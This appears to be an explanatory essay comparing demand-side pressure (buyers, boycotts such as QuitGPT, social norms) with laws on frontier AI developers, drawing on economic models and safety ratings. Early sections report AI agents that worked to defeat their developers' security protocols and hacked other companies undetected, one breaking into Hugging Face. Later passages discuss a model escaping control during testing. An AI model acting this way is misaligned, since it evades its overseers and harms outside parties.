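# Can buyers, professions and social norms reduce AI risk? Demand-side pressure compared with rules on developers

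## Demand-side levers, social norms and rules on developers

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Most proposals for making their models safer call for laws that set out what developers must test, report or refrain from doing, with a regulator to punish violations. But these companies also depend on people who don't make laws. Consumers can cancel subscriptions, a bank can write a safety condition into a contract, engineers can decline a piece of work, and public disapproval can influence the companies' decisions. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argued in *AI Governance through Markets* that work on AI governance has concentrated on regulation and paid too little attention to markets, though they did not think market forces alone could protect the public.

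Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers use stand-ins for it. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The European Union sets a lower threshold and can also designate smaller models individually, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and commitments by the Washington think tank CSIS.

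### The risks at issue

AI can harm its users, for instance when a chatbot manipulates someone or gives false advice that the person acts on. Misuse can harm third parties who had no part in the sale, as when an attacker uses a model to break into a company's network. Loss of human control means that an AI system pursues something neither its developer nor its user wants, and that they cannot readily stop it.

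There are recent cases of both misuse and loss of control. In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, of 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom cited apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products. He also cited AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that had worked to defeat their developers' security protocols and to hack other companies, sometimes undetected for months. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that one such agent, built by OpenAI, broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

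Demand-side pressure depends partly on who is harmed, because only customers can stop buying. A user misled by a chatbot can stop paying for it, but the victim of a cyberattack has usually bought nothing from the company whose model the attacker used.

Every US state bill that CSIS examined covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control. The bills set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, so an injury to a single user falls far below it. The European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

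### Three kinds of pressure

A supply-side rule is a legal duty on developers of AI models, such as to test, to report or to hold a licence. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit the most severe risks of their models.

A demand-side lever is pressure that works through what buyers purchase, refuse or require in a contract. A purchasing condition is a requirement that a supplier must meet to win or keep a contract. For example, a hospital might refuse to sign with a chatbot supplier until it has seen the results of an outside safety test. In a boycott, people organise to buy nothing from one named seller until it changes its conduct. A product refusal rejects a whole class of product, whoever sells it, as when a magazine accepts no AI-generated pictures.

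A social norm is a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. If every developer published a safety framework only because its engineers found it useful, that would be a shared habit rather than a norm. In May 2024, well before any US state required such frameworks, 20 leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included publishing them. These were voluntary commitments, meaning public promises about a company's conduct that no law requires. The norm is the expectation that a serious developer will have a framework, and that researchers, reporters and its own staff will think worse of a developer without one. Norms can also keep people from pursuing a line of work at all. A moratorium, which is an agreed and usually temporary halt, depends on norms wherever no law backs it.

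### Lessig's four constraints

The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) helps classify these pressures. It describes four constraints on what a person does: law, social norms, the market, and architecture, meaning the design of the physical or digital surroundings. A smoker, for example, faces laws about age and place, the annoyance of other people in the car, the price of a packet, and the design of the cigarette itself, since a smokeless one can be used in more places. A court or an offended passenger reacts after the person has acted, whereas a price or a locked door constrains the person at the moment of acting.

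| Pressure | Lessig's constraint | Who acts | On whom | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-side rule | Law | Legislatures, regulators, courts | Every developer within the law's scope | Fines, orders to correct or withdraw a model |
| Demand-side lever | Market | Consumers, firms, public bodies as customers | Sellers who want their money | Lost sales or a lost contract |
| Social norm | Norms | Colleagues, professions, the public | Companies and the people who work in them | Disapproval, lost standing, trouble hiring |
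| Technical safeguard | Design | The developer | The model and its users | None afterwards; the act becomes harder or impossible |

Design, unlike laws, buyers and norms, can reduce AI risk directly. A filter can block requests for help with a pathogen, and a secure server can stop thieves from taking a model's parameters. The other three reduce risk only by getting a developer to build such safeguards or to hold back a model that lacks them.

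Lessig also stressed that governments can use law to work through the other constraints, as when a tax raises the price of cigarettes. Tomei and colleagues have something similar in mind for AI. They want standardised disclosures, so that insurers, auditors, procurement officers and investors can put a price on AI risk, and they express the value of an AI investment to a firm as

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

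Here RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) the expected return, σ(X) the standard deviation of that return, and λ the firm's aversion to risk. Suppose a bank with a λ of 0.5 expects $10 million from an AI system, with a standard deviation of $4 million. The system is worth $8 million to the bank. A rival system with the same expected return and half the standard deviation, perhaps because its developer tested it better, is worth $9 million, so the bank should pay up to $1 million more for it. A market can reward careful development in this way. However, Tomei and colleagues note that E(X) counts only the firm's private returns unless someone deliberately includes costs to others. A model that makes other people less safe therefore has the same RAV unless liability, a contract or the buyer's own moral concern adds that cost to the calculation.

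### Two hard cases

A state that buys AI is both a customer and a lawmaker. California has guidelines on what its agencies may purchase and a statute, SB 53, on what developers must do, and Newsom cited both in the September order. They differ in what happens to a developer that refuses to comply. It can avoid a purchasing condition by giving up the state's business, but it cannot avoid SB 53 that way. A purchasing condition therefore remains a demand-side lever even when a statute requires officials to impose it, because the statute binds the officials and the developer can still decline to sell. The distinction weakens when the state is so large a customer that no developer can realistically give up its business. It weakens further if the people negotiating the contract also hold regulatory powers and let the seller know it.

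A company's own safety policy is harder to classify, since no legislature wrote it and perhaps no customer asked for it. On its own, it is a design plan with no outside penalty for breaking it. A social norm supports the policy when colleagues and reporters can punish a breach, and customers can enforce it if their contracts refer to it. New York's legislators have gone further with a law that will require large frontier developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, as the law firm Davis Polk explained in *New York Joins California* (2026).

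The company still writes the framework, though, so a developer that promises little can easily comply. The case for accepting this weakness is that detailed technical rules would soon be out of date. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey called mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a reasonable defence of the law's form, but it leaves open who, if anyone, will press developers to promise more.

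Some proposals that look like market measures are really legal rules. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026; Clark works at Anthropic) proposes that governments set the outcomes they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require companies to buy the services of one. The private regulators would compete for customers, which is meant to encourage better methods of oversight. Because the developers are the customers and are required to buy, this is a supply-side rule by the definitions above, though it is carried out through a market.

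### The binding rules in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest rules in force. Its AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including weapons, cyber offence, manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement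 Phase Begins* (2026). An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the duties on general-purpose models.

Enforcement has started. On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, observed that the Commission had not previously raised recall in public over specific incidents. Staffing is a practical limit on enforcement. Stan put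 the model evaluation unit at 36 people just before enforcement began.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents, and it extends whistleblower protections, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, while the maximum European fine would be about $300 million. A stricter predecessor, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and has since ordered a study of tougher amendments to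 SB 53.

New York has enacted its law but cannot enforce it until 1 January 2027, when developers' duties begin. These include reporting safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and a final, amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendment brought the law closer to California's by adopting the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers and cutting the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

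Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. No other state had required this, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues noted in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Legislators in California and New York had each considered mandatory outside evaluation but left it out of the final text. Most of the Illinois act applies from 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement from 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

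The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. A bipartisan bill to create federal oversight of frontier development went to House committees on 23 July 2026 and was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Trump administration has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 order set up a framework under which companies may give the government access to models before release, and five developers have agreed to evaluations by a federal testing centre. The administration has also used compulsion at least once, in an export control directive of 12 June that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. An order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so those laws could be blocked even though their effective dates are set.

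### The question

The American rules mostly require a developer to write down what it will do, disclose it, and keep to it. Legislators in California and New York acknowledged the limits of this in the statutes, writing that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Buyers and social norms could help if they can influence how much care a developer takes. The question is whether they can change what frontier developers train, test and release, and not only how they advertise it.

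Training covers which models a company builds and which safeguards it builds into them. Testing covers which dangers it looks for, who looks for them, and what result would stop a launch. Release covers when a model goes out, to whom, and with what limits. Pressure counts as effective only if it changes a decision at one of these points. New principles on a company's website do not meet that standard, and neither does a fall in subscriptions that does not change the next model.

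The causes of a developer's decision are difficult to establish. In April 2026, before the voluntary federal framework existed, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The restriction alone does not show whether customers or critics influenced the decision, or only the company's own alarm at what the model could do.

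## How buyers' pressure could change a developer's safety decisions

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to delay a launch by two months so that outside experts can test the model for help with cyberattacks. The claim that customers can influence this decision rests on five premises:

1. Buyers can tell safer developers from less safe ones.
2. Enough of them act on the difference.
3. The developer loses more from their leaving than it gains by cutting the precaution.
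4. It responds with safety work and not with publicity.
5. The business it loses does not go to an equally risky rival.

Proposals for using buyers' power often assume some of these without testing them. For example, Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposed that a council of randomly chosen citizens select a few "constitutions", documents that set out how a model should behave. Developers would have to adopt one of them to qualify for federal contracts. Frazier thought few developers would give up such lucrative contracts, and that large firms would come to prefer models that met the same standard. That may be right, but the article has no figures for what the contracts are worth to a developer or what compliance would cost.

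### Can buyers recognise a safer developer?

Buyers cannot judge some qualities of a product even after using it, as Michael Darby and Edi Karni pointed out in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Economists call products with such qualities credence goods. For example, a motorist whose car runs well after a repair still doesn't know whether the car needed the new part.

AI models are partly credence goods, meaning that buyers can't judge some of their qualities even after using them. A programmer soon finds out whether a model writes good code, but the code doesn't show whether the developer tested the model for help with pathogens or keeps its parameters on a secure server. A clean accident record is also weak evidence of care, because the worst accidents should be rare. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe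 each year and a careless one has a 2% chance. The careful developer has a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years, and the careless one has an 82% chance. If a buyer initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, ten years without a catastrophe should raise the buyer's estimate that it is careful to only 53%.

If buyers can't tell how careful a developer is, the developer can't charge more for being careful and can save money by being careless. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports an experiment on markets with this problem, in which 936 participants traded as buyers and sellers. Holding sellers liable for inadequate service made the market work much better. Letting buyers verify which service they had received, or letting sellers build a reputation, helped little. Competition lowered prices but did not improve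 the outcome unless sellers were liable. Laboratory trades differ greatly from contracts for AI models, but the result suggests that reputation and competition may not be enough to make developers careful.

Published ratings are one attempt to show how careful developers are. For the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June that included a survey five of the companies answered. Each company's score is an average of the experts' grades on the American scale, where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F. Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce another index, which measures only what companies disclose. For its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked 13 companies against 100 indicators covering the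 data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and its use after release. The average score was just under 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

| Company | Future of Life Institute: overall grade (score), July 2026 | Future of Life Institute: existential safety | Wan and colleagues: transparency group, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
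| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | Middle (average 36) |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | Middle |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | Middle (as Google) |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | Middle |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | Middle (as Alibaba) |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | Bottom (average 15) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | Middle |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Bottom |

The existential safety column covers a company's strategy for preventing the most extreme outcomes, its internal monitoring and control of its models, and its support for safety research. Frontier laws are mostly about these extreme risks, and the highest grade any company gets in this column is a D+.

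The transparency and safety ratings both put xAI and Mistral near the bottom. xAI discloses nothing about its training data, its models' risks or its steps to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The ratings are less helpful for judging the other companies. For example, Anthropic and DeepSeek are in the same transparency group, although Anthropic has the highest safety grade and DeepSeek has an F.

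Neither rating estimates the chance that a model will cause harm. Only four of the Safety Index's 37 indicators are benchmark results on how models behave, and most of the others concern procedures, policies and disclosure. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026) pointed out that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use. A bank that chooses Anthropic over Google DeepMind on these grades is choosing the company whose practices seven experts preferred. That preference is useful to know, but the bank can't tell from the 0.65-point gap whether Anthropic's models carry half the risk of Google DeepMind's or 99% of it.

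Tests of the models themselves would tell buyers more. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes tests that found large differences in how leading models behave as agents. Audits could reveal more still, because auditors can examine records that outsiders can't see. A White House task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The audits will help buyers only if buyers can see the findings.

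Business customers probably have an advantage over consumers because they can ask for documents before they sign a contract. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses disclosed considerably more than the rest, and these companies included the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. But none of those three is among the nine developers in the Safety Index, and Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored in the middle group. Wan and colleagues also doubted that market forces would improve disclosure on several of the least transparent subjects, such as training data and the effects of models after release.

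### Will enough buyers act?

A buyer who knows that another developer is safer may still not switch. Switching has drawbacks, such as losing a better product or having to rebuild the software that depends on it, and these fall entirely on the buyer who switches. If the developer they left then becomes more careful, everyone benefits, including customers who stayed and people who never used the product. Each buyer therefore does best by letting others leave, which economists call free riding.

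One buyer adds very little pressure. OpenAI (2026) reported more than a billion weekly users and more than two million business customers in August. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, about six billionths of the company's annual revenue at that month's rate. Suppose a precaution would be worth $1,000 to each of a billion users, and one user's departure has a one-in-a-million chance of making the company adopt it (the $1,000 and the probability are invented). The precaution would be worth $1 trillion to all the users combined, but the expected benefit to the user who leaves is a tenth of a cent, too little to justify spending a minute on cancelling.

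People sometimes pay for benefits that go mostly to others. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) tested this in American grocery stores. Sales of two popular coffees rose by almost 10% when they carried a Fair Trade label instead of a meaningless one. Sales of the more expensive coffee held steady when its price rose by 8%, but a 9% increase on the cheaper coffee cut its sales by 30%. So some buyers will pay for a supplier's conduct, but many will pay very little. The shoppers also had an easier choice than AI customers do, because the label was simple and the labelled coffee tasted the same as before.

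Recent sales of AI models fit the view that most customers choose on price and performance. In October, *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) cited reporting by The Information that software engineers were turning to OpenAI after a series of price cuts. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributed partly to models that were less useful in practice than rivals'. Anthropic had received the highest safety grade that July, but it also had the highest grade while growing far faster in the previous months, so sales figures alone don't show how much buyers care about safety.

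Free riding is a smaller problem when one buyer is large enough to influence the developer alone, or when campaigners get many small buyers to leave together, as the QuitGPT campaign against OpenAI tried to do. It also matters less when the precaution protects the buyer directly. A company that fears an agent will delete its files has its own reason to pay for a more reliable one. Nearly all the benefit of precautions against bioweapons or loss of control goes to other people, so buyers have much less reason of their own to pay for them.

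### How much revenue is at stake?

A consumer boycott would threaten less than half of OpenAI's revenue and perhaps a fifth of Anthropic's. OpenAI began 2026 with about 60% of its revenue from consumers and 40% from businesses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. By August businesses brought in more than consumers, and total revenue was running at $40 billion a year. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* put businesses' share of Anthropic's revenue at 80%, and forecast that only 5.4% of US internet users would use Anthropic's Claude weekly in 2026, against 30% for ChatGPT. Neither breakdown separates governments from other organisations, so it is hard to judge how much a government could achieve by withholding its business.

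Investors' money can cover a good deal of lost revenue. OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Losing 5% of its sales would have widened that $21 billion gap by $650 million, or about 3%. Anthropic is in an even stronger position. By Mowshowitz's reading of its filing for a public share sale, it had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and was bringing in more cash than it spent. However, it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so it needs its revenue to keep growing.

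Fast growth also makes lost customers harder to notice. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 45% in the third quarter. If a safety scandal had driven away customers who accounted for 2% of that quarter's revenue, revenue would still have risen by about 42%.

A share sale gives a developer more to lose from buyers' pressure, because investors pay for the revenue they expect in future years. On 18 November 2026, Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). That valuation is about 22 times the company's annualized third-quarter revenue. If investors held to that multiple, a lasting loss of $100 million in yearly revenue would reduce the company's value by about $2.2 billion.

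But investors apply the same multiple to revenue from an early launch, so a share sale can also make precautions more expensive. OpenAI filed for its own share sale in June and was seeking a valuation of up to $1 trillion, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026). By December it reportedly wanted staff to prioritize short-term revenue over adding users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026). A company with that priority has more reason to worry about losing a large customer, but also more reason to avoid a two-month delay.

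A company's legal structure can weaken pressure from shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. Anthropic's founders control a company that holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, and a separate trust can choose most of the board. Outside shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to drop or adopt a precaution.

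### When does a precaution pay?

Let C be the cost of a precaution, including any sales lost through delay. Let p be the chance that buyers learn the developer has left it out, s the share of revenue that then leaves, and R the revenue at stake. If the developer cares only about money, it takes the precaution when

p × s × R > C

The table applies this to a precaution that costs $100 million. All the numbers are invented.

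| Situation | p | s | R | Expected loss | Does the precaution pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few buyers would notice or leave | 30% | 2% | $10 billion | $60 million | No |
| More of them would leave | 30% | 5% | $10 billion | $150 million | Yes |
| An audit makes discovery likelier | 60% | 2% | $10 billion | $120 million | Yes |
| Same audit, but only consumers would react | 60% | 2% | $4 billion | $48 million | No |

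If the audit is in place and all customers react, the developer takes the precaution even though only 2% of its revenue is at stake. Pressure can therefore work without large numbers of buyers leaving, as long as they are likely to find out when a developer skips a precaution, so campaigners have reason to spend money on testing and disclosure as well as on recruiting supporters.

The formula probably overstates buyers' power, because a developer that loses a customer also saves the cost of serving that customer. If that cost is half of revenue, the expected loss falls from $120 million to $60 million, and the precaution then costs more than it is expected to save.

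A share sale can increase both the expected loss and the gain from skipping a precaution. Suppose that the 2% loss in the first row would be permanent and that investors value the company at 20 times its revenue. The expected loss rises from $60 million to $1.2 billion, far above the precaution's cost. But if skipping the precaution would also add $100 million of revenue every year, by getting the product to customers before a rival's, that gain would be worth $2 billion at the same multiple, so the developer would skip the precaution.

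This second calculation resembles the way developers describe their own position. In Mowshowitz's account of the filing, Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Its managers would see a precaution that slows this work as a serious competitive risk, and a small loss of customers would not persuade them to adopt it.

Managers do not always choose the option that earns the most. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Buyers can press for fewer limits, as the Pentagon did, so their pressure can push a developer towards more risk as well as less. The product p × s × R applies in the same way to a buyer who dislikes a safeguard.

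### Safety work or publicity?

A developer that fears losing customers can also try to persuade them to stay. In the case of the likely audit, the expected loss is $120 million. Suppose a $10 million advertising campaign would halve the share of revenue lost, from 2% to 1%. The expected loss would fall to $60 million, and the total cost of $70 million would be less than the $100 million precaution, so the developer would choose to advertise. If buyers trust the audit more than the advertisements, and the campaign persuades only a tenth of those who would have left to stay, the total would be $118 million and the precaution would be cheaper.

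Ratings can themselves encourage publicity, depending on what they count. The transparency index's average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. Companies had supplied new information on an average of nearly 17 indicators each, so being scored did change what they published. The average then fell to about 41 in 2025, partly because Wan and colleagues had revised the indicators and added companies, but they also found companies withholding information they had once disclosed. Some of the change therefore did not last, and a company can disclose more without making its model any less dangerous. The Safety Index has a milder version of this problem, since two of its indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence.

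Public promises have also proved easy to withdraw. The Safety Index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous thresholds. They also found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were more reassuring in public than their companies' commercial conduct justified. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report to suggest that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement ready. A buyer who chose one of these companies for its pledge has received less than the company promised and may not know that the pledge has changed.

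Developers can also respond to worried buyers by promising to cover their losses. Tomei and colleagues note that some AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities of this kind to keep up their sales. An indemnity gives the provider a reason to prevent the losses it would have to pay for, but it doesn't help other people harmed by the model unless they can claim against the customer.

Publicity is more likely to lead to real precautions when a law like New York's or a customer's contract lets someone hold the company to what it has said.

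### Where does the business go?

Customers who leave one developer usually still want an AI model. Leakage is the part of a risky activity that moves to another seller or country when pressure falls on one. Let h_A be the hazard per unit of use at developer A, for instance the expected number of serious incidents per million hours, and h_B the hazard at developer B. If buyers move x units from A to B, expected harm falls by x × h_A at A and rises by x × h_B at B. The total changes by

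x × (h_B − h_A)

Suppose customers move 10 million hours of use from A to B, and A's hazard is 4 incidents per million hours (again, invented numbers). If B's hazard is 3, the move prevents 10 incidents. If B's hazard is also 4, the move prevents none, however many customers took part. If B's hazard is 6, the move causes 20 more incidents.

Some customers may stop using AI instead of switching. If 90% of the use moves to an equally risky rival and the other 10% stops, leaving A prevents 4 of the 40 incidents that A's model would have caused in those hours.

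The ratings suggest that the effect of switching developers depends on which one the customer moves to. Anthropic scores 0.38 points higher than OpenAI on the Safety Index, while xAI scores 1.63 points lower. These points don't measure hazard, but a gap of 1.63 is large enough to create a serious possibility that a customer leaving OpenAI will choose a poor replacement. Open-weight models did worst in the tracker's tests, according to Whitehead's report, and buyers who have downloaded one have no seller to press.

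The calculation also assumes that risk rises and falls with use. This is reasonable for bad advice to users and roughly right for misuse. But a thief can steal a model before anyone has bought access to it, and a model could escape its developer's control during internal testing. Moving customers from one developer to another affects these dangers only indirectly, by changing how much money each developer has and what each decides to do next.

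Buyers can influence developer A's safety decisions even by threatening to move to an equally risky developer B. A loses their revenue whether or not B is safer, so the threat alone can be enough to persuade A to adopt the precaution they want. But the threat is less believable when no alternative is safer, because buyers who care about safety gain nothing by switching. They can make it more believable by naming the precaution and promising their business to whichever developer adopts it first. They also have to be willing to come back, since a developer that has lost its customers for good has no commercial reason to do what they asked.

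## Boycotts of one AI company

A boycott can hurt a company in two ways, which the management scholar Brayden King called market disruption and mediated disruption in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011). In market disruption, customers take their money elsewhere, or investors sell their shares because they expect trouble. In mediated disruption, the media spread the campaigners' accusations and damage the company's reputation. The formula p × s × R > C covers only lost sales, but a developer that loses almost no customers may still give way if the accusations worry its staff, investors or the politicians who could regulate it.

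### How often boycotts succeed

King studied 133 boycotts of listed companies in the United States between 1990 and 2005, each reported by at least one of five national newspapers. The boycotts had 189 targets, and he had enough data to analyse 177. About 25% of the boycotts won a concession, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), a summary by his own university. In his earlier study, from 2008, 53 of 144 companies (37%) conceded, according to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Both figures are probably too high for boycotts in general, because a boycott that no national newspaper mentioned could not enter the sample. King also counted a public promise to meet the demands as a concession, even if the company later broke it.

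To measure how investors reacted, King compared each share's return with the return that its usual relation to the market would predict:

abnormal return = R_j − (α_j + β_j · R_m)

Here R_j is the company's return on the day and R_m is the market's. King estimated α_j and β_j from the 239 days before the event. Suppose a share normally moves in step with the market, so that α_j is 0 and β_j is 1. If the market rises by 1% on the day campaigners announce a boycott and the share rises by 0.4%, the abnormal return is −0.6%. The average target lost about half a percent over the day of the announcement and the day after.

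Boycotts did more damage when newspapers kept covering them. In King's paper, on days when a newspaper published a new article about the boycott, the return was lower by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points for each article that had already appeared. An early follow-up article therefore did little harm, while one that came after five or six others could lower the return by 2 percentage points or more. The Kellogg School's summary gives a slightly different result, an average fall of 0.7% for each day of national coverage.

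Media attention also predicted whether a company would concede, while the fall in its share price was at most a weak predictor. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017), King called media attention the best predictor of success, ahead of petition signatures or the number of consumers who joined. "The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue," he said. Coverage may have less influence on concessions than this suggests, since reporters probably give more coverage to boycotts that already look likely to win. King also wondered whether companies might now do better to wait out a boycott, because so many compete for attention that the public soon forgets each one.

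Purchase records support his view of sales. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a Latin food brand, praised President Trump. Opponents called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters urged people to buy more. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2022) found that Goya's sales rose by 22%, but the increase disappeared within three weeks. The data covered 33,486 households that bought Goya products, and Latino customers did not cut their purchases, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023). News coverage would have led people to expect a sharp fall in sales, since only 18 of the more than 1,500 stories with Goya in the headline mentioned the campaign to buy more.

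Boycotts sometimes cut a company's sales sharply. Bud Light's sales fell by 28% in the three months after it worked with a transgender influencer in April 2023, according to *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (2024). Bud Light drinkers could pick up another light beer from the same shelf, whereas some Goya products, such as its Adobo seasoning, had no close equivalent. ChatGPT is more like Bud Light, since several other chatbots do similar work at a similar price. But losses on this scale are unusual. A study of card payments and store visits at more than 500 firms found that bad publicity about a firm's social or environmental conduct had little effect, and that visits almost always returned to normal within six weeks, according to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (2026).

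Business customers can boycott a company too. In June 2020 civil rights groups, including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP, asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for July because of how it handled hate speech. More than 1,000 companies joined. Facebook's shares fell by about 8% on the day that Unilever, one of the world's largest advertisers, announced that it would stop, but they recovered within two weeks. Facebook had about nine million advertisers, and the hundred largest brought in only 16% of its revenue. In the quarter that included the boycott, its revenue was 22% higher than a year earlier.

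Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told staff that the advertisers would soon be back and that Facebook would not change its policies over a small part of its revenue. Yet that summer Facebook widened its ban on hateful advertisements, began to label rule-breaking posts that it left up because they were newsworthy, and agreed to create a senior civil rights role. The organisers complained that it had ignored most of their ten demands. Facebook's revenue kept growing, so the damage to its reputation probably explains these changes better than lost sales do.

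### The QuitGPT campaign

QuitGPT, the largest boycott of an AI company so far, began in early February 2026, initially in protest at political donations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The couple gave another $25 million to Leading the Future, a fund that lobbies for looser AI regulation, Financial News (2026) reported. The campaign spread mainly through social media. The organisers told Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose information, that one of the campaign's first Instagram posts drew 20 million views (*Raving Against the Machine*, 2026).

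The campaign grew much faster after 27 February, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its AI. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the military's classified networks. QuitGPT accused OpenAI of accepting terms that allowed mass surveillance and "killer robots", and planned a protest at its headquarters for 3 March (Farrant, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, 2026).

The most widely quoted figure about the boycott comes from the market research firm Sensor Tower. Americans' uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% from Friday to Saturday 28 February, to almost four times Friday's number, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Lee gave no totals from which to calculate the share of users who left. Over the four days from 28 February, daily uninstalls averaged about three times their level in the previous month.

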